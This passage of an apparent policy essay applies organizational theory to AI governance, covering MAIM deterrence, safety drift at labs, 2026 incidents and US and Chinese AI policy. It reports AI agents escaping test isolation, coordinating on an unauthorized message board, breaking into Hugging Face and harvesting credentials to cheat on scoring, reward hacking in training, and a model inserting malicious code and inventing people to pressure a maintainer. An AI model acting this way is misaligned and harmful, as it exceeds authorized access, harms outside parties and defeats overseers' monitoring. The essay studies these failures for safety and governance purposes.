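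Delaney breaks the prediction that MAIM will delay AI development by at least six months into three steps and gives each a rough probability: 70% that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, 60% that it will then resort to sabotage, and 60% that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The last step assumes that Washington can make its labs stop. If the chance of that were only 80%, the total would fall to about 20%.

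### Where the nuclear comparison is weak

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Researchers repeatedly pointed to the same differences between the two technologies. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is largely software, which is hard to monitor, and it changes quickly. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start. People also agree nowhere near as much about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima.

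Some of these differences strengthen the organizational critique. Every officer in SAC was formally under the president's command, but an AI lab also answers to its owners and customers. A country can count and guard its warheads, but anyone who copies a trained model's weights has a working model, and the owner may not notice. Other differences weaken the critique. The operators of a data center do not have to respond within 30 minutes or lose the ability to respond at all, so an AI race is less tightly coupled than a nuclear alert. There is also much less evidence, because historians have decades of nuclear accidents to study but no record of countries trying to operate under MAIM.

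Hatz thinks the comparison is useful despite the differences. It gives researchers a precise vocabulary and cautionary examples of failed policies, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. A nuclear policy can be informative precisely because it would not work for AI.

Mazarr thinks MAIM takes the wrong lesson from the Cold War. He argues that peace depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless, while MAIM relies on the constant threat of a first strike. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects while making their own harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience. Like Blair, who wanted to rely on submarines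 that could wait, they want to remove the pressure to act early.

When a country puts its data centers underground, Mazarr can see a defensive step that discourages attack, while Hendrycks and Khoja would see a sign that the country might be preparing a bid for dominance. But the company that owns the data centers might be worried about thieves, in which case the construction would be very little evidence of what the government intended. Allison and Zelikow made the same point about a military unit following its routine.

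### The case for keeping it simple

A model with two players has advantages. Roussel and colleagues need only a few variables to show that a pause can serve a state's own interests, which contradicts a common argument against trying one. If they had included every agency, lab and election, readers might not have been able to tell which assumption produced the result. Bendor and Hammond criticized Allison's governmental politics model for a similar problem.

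Competition may also push different organizations into similar behavior. Tan describes safety testing as a tax on speed. A lab whose leaders care about safety and a lab whose leaders want only money may both cut their testing if each expects the other to get ahead. An analyst could then predict what both labs would do without knowing anything about their committees or founders. Waltz made a similar argument about states.

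The argument is most convincing for mistakes that competition punishes quickly, such as releasing a product late. It is much less convincing for MAIM, because no government has experience handling a mistaken report about a rival's superintelligence. Even if competition might make two countries equally eager to win, their intelligence agencies could still differ in how well they recognize a false alarm.

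## What do AI labs look like as organizations?

A strategist who models an AI lab as a single player assumes that its decision-makers know everything that anyone in the lab knows. Accident researchers have studied many organizations where this was not true. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) use that research to argue that AI labs are prone to drift toward disaster even if their staff are competent and well-meaning.

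Their main concept comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of a breach of safety norms because earlier breaches did no harm. Vaughan found that the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe, whereas a common explanation for such disasters is that managers weigh the risks of breaking a rule against the benefits and take a gamble. If AI developers are like the people who approved the launch, proposals such as Tan's to make developers pay for any harm may work less well than hoped, because a penalty only deters people who think they might incur it.

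### Four ways to stop noticing a danger

The night before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold weather might make the boosters' rubber seals fail. NASA had already postponed the launch several times. Its managers had come to expect anyone who wanted a delay to prove that flying was dangerous, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe. They went ahead, and all seven astronauts died. Barkett and colleagues call this mechanism "production pressure".

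Engineers had also seen the seals erode on earlier flights, and each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable, an example of false assurance from prior success. By the test applied earlier to the years without a nuclear war, the shuttle's 24 safe flights before the disaster rule out only a risk above about 12% per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Those 24 flights were too few to show who was right. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. Anyone who modeled NASA as a rational actor would have had to decide whether the engineers' estimate or the managers' was NASA's.

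Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way dividing up work and reporting through a hierarchy can keep information from the people who need it, even if nobody is hiding anything. Barkett and colleagues illustrate it with the Three Mile Island accident. The plant's operators had become used to handling small faults with informal workarounds that they did not systematically report. When a valve stuck open in March 1979, their instruments gave contradictory readings and they misunderstood what the reactor was doing. Perrow attributed the same accident to the plant's complexity, and the two explanations are compatible.

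The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after software reacted to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had given the software more power during development and let it rely on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to oversee, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers' concerns. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds that Boeing pointed to the system's good record on a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in ways that pilots did not know about.

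Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms in AI labs, but their evidence is uneven. For production pressure, they cite the race between companies and countries, and the safety researchers who resigned because they thought products were coming first. This shows that the pressure exists. For false assurance, they argue that labs treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence that the next model will be safe. They find structural secrecy in the separation between safety teams, product teams and executives. On oversight, they compare the labs to Boeing because the labs write, conduct and enforce their own safety evaluations. The comparison is fair, but the word "erosion" doesn't quite fit because the labs had hardly any oversight to begin with.

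### What can three failures prove?

Barkett and colleagues chose these disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which they rarely do for organizations that have not failed. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster.

Suppose 1,000 organizations run hazardous technologies, 10 of them have a disaster, and all 10 show the four mechanisms. The risk of a disaster at another organization with the same mechanisms depends on how many of the other 990 also have them.

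| Share of the 990 with all four mechanisms | Chance of disaster for an organization with all four |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry it examined, including oil and gas, rail and healthcare. They take this as support for their argument, and it does suggest that the mechanisms are widespread. But if they are widespread, the bottom row is the most realistic one, and there an organization with all four mechanisms is hardly more likely to have a disaster than the average of 1%. (A 1% chance would still be alarming if the disaster could be as bad as some AI researchers fear.)

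They propose a way to tell drift from learning by looking at how labs revise their published safety policies. Revisions should follow new information about safety if a lab is learning, but follow a competitor's moves and become more permissive if it is drifting. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, updated the company's thresholds for models that can automate AI research or help develop new biological and chemical weapons. A single revision isn't enough to distinguish learning from drift, but dozens across several companies might be.

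### What OpenAI knew, and who knew it

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, each pursuing a task over many steps with little supervision. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But they needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a shared internal service that could reach the internet.

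In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on this service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became a message board. Some agents also discovered how to reach the internet through it. Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to find out how OpenAI would score the test, so that they could cheat on it.

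The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that its staff had several chances to notice.

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the board |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
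| July 5 | After the service crashed, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it | They rebuilt the service with tighter permissions, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | Staff learned that Hugging Face had announced a break-in | They asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alarm led responders to Hugging Face passwords and keys that the agents had collected | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

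Different people at OpenAI probably knew different parts of the story. Treating OpenAI as a single actor implies that it knew in May that agents were getting onto the internet, let them carry on, and then asked the victim of the attack an innocent question. On July 5 the responders followed their routine for a compromised server. They closed the holes they had found, reported the flaw to the service's developer and got the server running again. They had no routine for agents that cooperate without permission. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the agents' message board, and by July 8 the agents had made another.

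OpenAI also had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. It covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but nobody had extended it to these tests. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what to look for.

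The test itself made matters worse. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Whoever approved the test had in effect given hundreds of very persistent agents a reason to look for another way to pass.

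The incident is good evidence of structural secrecy. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's staff had gradually become used to breaking a safety norm, because the on-call staff's decision to tolerate suspicious activity on June 27 is only one case.

OpenAI has since written rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. After the most serious alarms, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof back on the people who want to continue. Deciding to pause a software test is also much easier than the decision facing an officer at Strategic Air Command who saw missiles on a screen, because pausing a test is almost always safe. For example, if a pause wastes $10,000 of computing time and a break-in costs $10 million, pausing is worthwhile when there is more than a 0.1% chance that the alarm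 is real.

### An evaluator with nothing to sell

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization inside a government department, tests models for dangerous abilities. It has no product to release ahead of competitors. If commercial pressure were the main cause of these failures, AISI should have avoided them.

In July 2026 AISI tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network, running it 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the limits of the test in 10 runs and took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

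AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes this as standard for AISI's cyber tests at the time. AISI wanted to know what the models could do with the tools a human attacker would have. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Allison's rule of inference fits this case, since AISI was doing in July what it had done before. The case also looks like false assurance from prior success, although giving agents internet access broke no rule, and there may be no established norm to deviate from with a technology this new.

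AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the test. The unauthorized activity began on July 25, and on July 28 AISI's general security system detected data leaving through a network that disguises the source of its traffic. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. They had a good routine for responding to a security incident once they knew about it, much as OpenAI did on July 5.

Four incidents at Anthropic involved a handoff between organizations, since one outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three cases. Staff found the fourth, from January, only while gathering records for METR,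 a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, when they noticed that the first search had missed some. A much larger search, starting from 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious.

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that these incidents had different causes but shared one failure. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, defended AISI's experiment as good science but agreed that it should have had monitoring designed for it from the start.

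Routines and permissions do not fully explain what happened at AISI, because most of the agents with the same access stayed within the limits. Mythos 5 exceeded them in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later replayed the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A better-run test would have contained this behavior but not removed it from the model.

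### How much can outsiders check?

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. They had agreed with OpenAI beforehand on seven questions, nearly all about the agents. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope, as were the events in May. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The investigation therefore provides independent evidence of how the agents behaved, but the account of who at OpenAI knew what comes from OpenAI.

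METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report had different limits. Anthropic argued in the report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

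Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because its safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so anyone who read only that version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

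Reviewers who rely on a company's report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they will miss facts that never reached the people who wrote it. If OpenAI had published a risk report in June 2026, its authors might have known nothing about the message board and left it out in good faith. To learn about it, a reviewer would have needed to talk to the team that saw it.

This is a reason to give outsiders access, and Anthropic has started to do so. In October it announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and that it could not veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already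 crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

Access alone won't settle these disputes. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies do not yet make standardized safety claims that anyone could clearly prove or disprove. Nobody has agreed on a way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, whereas an aviation inspector can check a part against a specification.

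### Who decides at OpenAI?

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Four of the six directors made the decision, and they had the legal authority to make it. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to fire Altman. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

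A law firm that reviewed the OpenAI board's November 2023 firing of Sam Altman concluded in March 2024 that the board had lost trust in him and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Many people had seen the firing as a fight between safety and profit. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, trust and safety were hard to separate, because a board needs reliable information about safety to oversee it.

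Allison's governmental politics model fits this crisis better than it fits Kennedy's decisions in 1962. Hoyt expected that kind of politics to matter when a group makes the decision, its members disagree and no one person can settle the question. All three conditions held at OpenAI. The employees were loyal to Altman, but they also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. OpenAI had no single goal in November 2023, because the board on Friday and the staff on Monday wanted different things.

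A later dispute is harder to interpret. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on a team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, for allegedly leaking information. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a document about safety preparations, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing anything sensitive. He also said that OpenAI had earlier reprimanded him for sending board members a memo about weak security, and had told him that the memo was a major reason for firing him. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

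Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the document and the company's rules about sharing it. But even a justified firing might make other employees less willing to pass on bad news or talk to an evaluator. Sagan found that operators stop reporting mistakes when they expect punishment.

### Do teams of agents behave like organizations?

AI labs increasingly give work to large groups of agents, which can develop habits of their own. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had helped produce the main model involved. As the run went on, agents more often probed surrounding computer systems for shortcuts. They also found ways to communicate without permission. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever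 scores well, and some of the cheating scored well. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a flaw that let it copy the original, and the scoring system rewarded the copying.

This resembles normalization of deviance, but in Vaughan's account people come to accept a breach because nothing bad follows from it, whereas OpenAI's training rewarded some breaches. That is closer to what Sagan called goal displacement, because a high score replaced an honest solution as the goal. OpenAI concludes only that this may have contributed to the agents' behavior in July.

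The agents that attacked Hugging Face had formed something like an organization. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They divided up the work and used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid getting in each other's way. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and some of the agents that accepted them passed parts of the work on to others. It also appointed recruiters, which persuaded agents with little time left to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% took part. (These agents had already found an unauthorized message board, so they were not typical of the tens of thousands in the tests.)

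But the agents were a poorly controlled organization. One agent hesitated because it recognized that running code on Hugging Face's servers was unauthorized. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. A Minuteman crew had to authenticate an order before obeying it, while this agent accepted one from a peer with no authority to give it. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

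Agents also lack much of what Allison and Sagan used to explain human organizations. They have no careers to protect or budgets to defend, and most of these ran for a few days at most. But many of them are copies of the same model, so they are likely to share blind spots. Using one copy to check another is a bit like SAC sending all its telephone lines through a single relay station. Wijk and colleagues faced this problem themselves, because they had too many transcripts to read and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze them. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

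### The case for treating a lab as one actor

AI labs are much younger and smaller than the US military, and a few people have great power over them. The 2023 crisis strengthened Altman's position. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Dario Amodei helped found Anthropic and still runs it. Krasner argued that presidents get their way when they pay attention to an issue, and the same seems true of these executives. Within five days of linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had stopped all use of the model mainly responsible. It also paused a major stage of training for the models it planned to release next, moved staff to security work and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Cotra notes that Anthropic reported slowing some of its training too.

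The labs also write down more than Boeing or NASA did about how their technology might cause a disaster. Anthropic's risk report presents its argument as numbered claims that critics can attack individually. Barkett and colleagues concede that the AI safety community is more aware of the risks than those organizations were, but argue that awareness does not help if the structure stays the same. They admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

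The labs and AISI have also disclosed their incidents quickly by nuclear standards. AISI published its first account a week after it discovered the problem, and OpenAI released a detailed report within six weeks, whereas Soviet commanders suppressed the story of the submarine B-59 for almost 40 years. Advocates of high reliability theory could fairly say that this is how organizations learn. But Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and incidents that harm nobody outside a company are easier to miss or keep quiet.

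The single-actor model therefore works reasonably well for decisions that a chief executive makes personally, such as whether to pause a large training run. It works badly for inferring a lab's intentions from what its systems did. No human at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face. If the agents had broken into a Chinese lab instead, Chinese officials might have mistaken the break-in for the kind of deliberate sabotage that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on, while OpenAI's executives could honestly have denied any involvement for at least a week.

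## What do governments look like in AI policy?

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to show the government their most powerful models before releasing them. Participation was voluntary, and under the order's terms, its section on new models could not be read as authorizing a mandatory license. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreigner could use its two best models, and Anthropic took both offline that evening. A foreign government that thought of the United States as one actor would have had to work out a single aim behind both decisions.

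### Eighteen days in June

The two models were Mythos 5, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against that use. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), written for Fortune, reconstructs the days around the withdrawal.

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 21 | Trump | Dropped a draft of the order hours before he was due to sign it |
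| June 2 | Trump | Signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework |
| June 5 | Trump | Signed a memorandum on getting the best models to national security staff |
| June 9 | Anthropic | Released Fable 5 |
| June 11 | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive | Told officials that Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12 | Commerce Department | Required a license for foreign use of both models |
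| June 26 | Commerce Department | Let selected partners use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce Department | Lifted the controls; Fable 5 returned the next day |

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), put three departments in charge of the framework: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency. Commerce was only one of the offices they had to consult. The NSA's director would decide which models were powerful enough to be covered, and developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. A separate clause left every agency's existing legal powers intact.

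Commerce's letter cited two of those existing powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One comes from a 2018 law that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other comes from a regulation that lets it tell a company that an export needs a license because the item might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Export law also treats giving a foreigner inside the United States access to controlled technology as an export, so the letter covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, it cut off all of them.

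The letter did not violate the order, because the order's promise about licensing applied only to its section on new models. A company reading the news that week could understandably have missed the distinction.

### Read as a single plan

An analyst using Allison's rational model can build a plausible strategy out of these events. In this account, the United States wanted early control over models that can break into computers but did not want to be seen regulating AI, so it offered a voluntary scheme and punished the first company that displeased it as a warning to the others. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In July, according to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal"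 if they did not follow the order's voluntary path. Stratfor, a firm that sells geopolitical analysis, treated the June moves as a shift in national strategy.

Chinese officials would have had more evidence to interpret. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the June 5 memorandum directed agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals." A week later, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of those models. Together, the memorandum and the ban look like a plan to keep the best hacking tools for American spies.

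The speed of the shutdown might also have impressed Washington's rivals. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and had taken the models down by 10 p.m. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction requires governments that can make their labs stop, and here one did so in less than five hours. But the letter stopped only distribution. Anthropic's American employees could still use the models and train new ones, and AI systems that did AI research would do it inside the company. The episode is therefore weak evidence that Washington could halt the work its rivals fear most.

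The idea of a single plan also fits some of the facts poorly. If the government wanted companies to trust a voluntary scheme, it was strange to frighten them seven weeks before the scheme was due. And if the aim was to keep the best tools for American spies, the letter was badly designed. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) quotes sources who said that some of the NSA's own analysts were losing the model.

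### The only tool in the box

On June 12 the agencies in charge of the framework had no tests, threshold or agreed procedure. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation. In remarks that PYMNTS relayed, he said the government had hired none of the experts it needed and had ended up with an "almost vibes-based system."

Commerce, however, already had a procedure it could use, the "is-informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that it needs a license for exports that would not normally require one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Commerce could also act alone, in an afternoon. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications,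 but Kessler testified that they do not have to approve these letters and that no interagency review took place.

This explains the result's odd form better than any goal does. A criminal in Ohio could exploit a bypassed safeguard as easily as one in another country, but an export control can only separate foreigners from Americans. Officials used it because it was already available, much as Allison expected leaders to choose from the programs their organizations already know. The trouble at the NSA also fits this explanation, since an interagency review exists partly to catch such side effects. How much the NSA lost is uncertain. Its teams that test government networks reportedly had access to Mythos only through Anthropic's program for trusted organizations, but Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026) reported that the agency's preview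 version was probably unaffected.

Allison's rule of inference would still have failed badly here. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Kessler's bureau told companies that remote access to software was not an export. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule on exporting AI models, because the rule would have stifled innovation. Anyone who expected Commerce to act in June as it had in May would have predicted no controls at all. The organizational model explains the letter's routine form but not its nearly unprecedented content.

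### Ninety days, fourteen days, thirty days

The bargaining started before Trump signed the order. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some people in the industry wanted 14. Trump reportedly dropped the draft after objections from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. The version he signed allowed 30 days. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a former counsel to the vice president concluded that Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war," because the signed order was practically the same as the May draft.

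The route the warning took also mattered. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass. Jassy then mentioned it on a White House call scheduled for another topic, and officials sent him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the response to Mythos because he feared attacks on banks. If the warning had gone only to the Commerce Department center that tests AI models, it might have led to the technical argument Anthropic wanted about how serious the bypass was.

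Other officials had been waiting for a chance to act. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations that would get Mythos, and then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. If this is right, the NSA was seeking export controls before Amazon found the problem they were meant to remedy.

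Officials later gave a variety of reasons:

- The letter itself cited the danger that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Reuters reporting in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
- A source told Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos.
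- Sacks said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix the bypass, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release.
- Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

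Allison's governmental politics model predicts this kind of disagreement, because people who support the same action often want it for different reasons. But a rational government can also have several goals, as Bendor and Hammond pointed out, and nothing on the list strictly rules out the rest.

Most of the evidence for the bargaining story comes from anonymous sources who had a motive to blame someone else. Allison's interviews had the same weakness. Neither Fortune's reconstruction nor the Axios article describes what Trump decided on June 12. If he ordered the letter, Krasner's view that presidents get their way when they pay attention would fit better than Allison's.

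Each of the three models explains a different part of the event, roughly as they did for Cuba. Almost any American government would have reacted to a public AI model that might help people break into banks. The routines at Commerce explain why the reaction was a ban on foreigners, and the quarrels among officials are the best available explanation of why the ban was imposed on Anthropic that week.

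### Banned by the Pentagon, used by the NSA

Anthropic was already fighting another part of the government, the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War. In July 2025 it had signed a $200 million contract with the department that barred the use of its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans." In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, told his staff to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He gave Amodei until February 27 to accept the new language, and Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through a later court opinion.

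The NSA, which belongs to the same department, reportedly began using Mythos in offensive operations while the administration was trying to phase Anthropic out, according to Breaking Defense. One paragraph of the June 5 memorandum told agencies to end contracts with uncooperative AI companies but let the agencies apply for waivers if national security required it. On June 13 Hegseth posted that his department had kicked Anthropic out of the building "forever."

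Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) pointed out that one department now considered Anthropic too dangerous for the government to use, and another considered it too dangerous for foreigners. These judgments are compatible, since a very powerful tool can have an unreliable supplier. It is harder to explain why the first department would order contractors to remove a product as a security risk while the NSA, which is part of that department, relied on the same company's newest model. One explanation is that Hegseth's office cared about who sets the terms of a contract, while the NSA wanted a tool that worked. This is simpler than defending the rational model by saying that the United States had weighed the risk and made an exception.

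Two courts then reached different conclusions. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California called one of the designations "unlawful retaliation." On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) explains that both rulings could stand because the department had used two separate legal bases. A foreign analyst asking whether the United States regards Anthropic as a security risk would therefore need to specify which office and which law.

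### Who makes AI policy in China?

China scholars have doubted since the 1980s that the Chinese government acts as a single unit, though Western writers on AI often assume it does. Kenneth Lieberthal, an American political scientist, described the system in that decade as "fragmented authoritarianism." In his account, authority below the very top is split among ministries and provinces, which have to bargain before anything happens.

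China splits AI policy among several bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online content, decides which chatbots may serve the public. The National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy, and separate ministries handle industry and science. Since 2023, a Communist Party commission has supervised science and technology. Provinces and cities pay for many of the data centers.

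The clearest written evidence of bargaining is China's 2023 regulation on generative AI. In April, the Cyberspace Administration alone published a draft that required a model's output to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Seven agencies, including those for economic planning, industry and science, issued the final version in July. It required only effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted models that a company does not offer to the public. The agencies with an interest in growth probably pushed for the changes, although the published texts do not show who asked for what.

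Local governments have been harder to steer. After the central government made AI a priority, cities built so many data centers that many stood idle by 2025. That July Xi Jinping, China's leader, asked at a Party conference whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. His question suggests that the provinces were not carrying out a single plan.

On security, the central government has overridden firms more successfully. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying AI chips that the American company Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, even though the companies wanted them. But firms can't always do what officials want. The Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged the Chinese lab DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company. The training runs kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's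 chips for training.

The evidence on China is much thinner than the American record. No Chinese official has had to explain an AI decision to a hostile legislator, and no lab has sued a ministry over one and won a published opinion. Outsiders mostly see final documents, official speeches and leaks to foreign newspapers. China may look more unified than the United States partly because its arguments happen in private. Scholars who expect fragmentation can also overstate it, by treating the differences between any two drafts as evidence of it.

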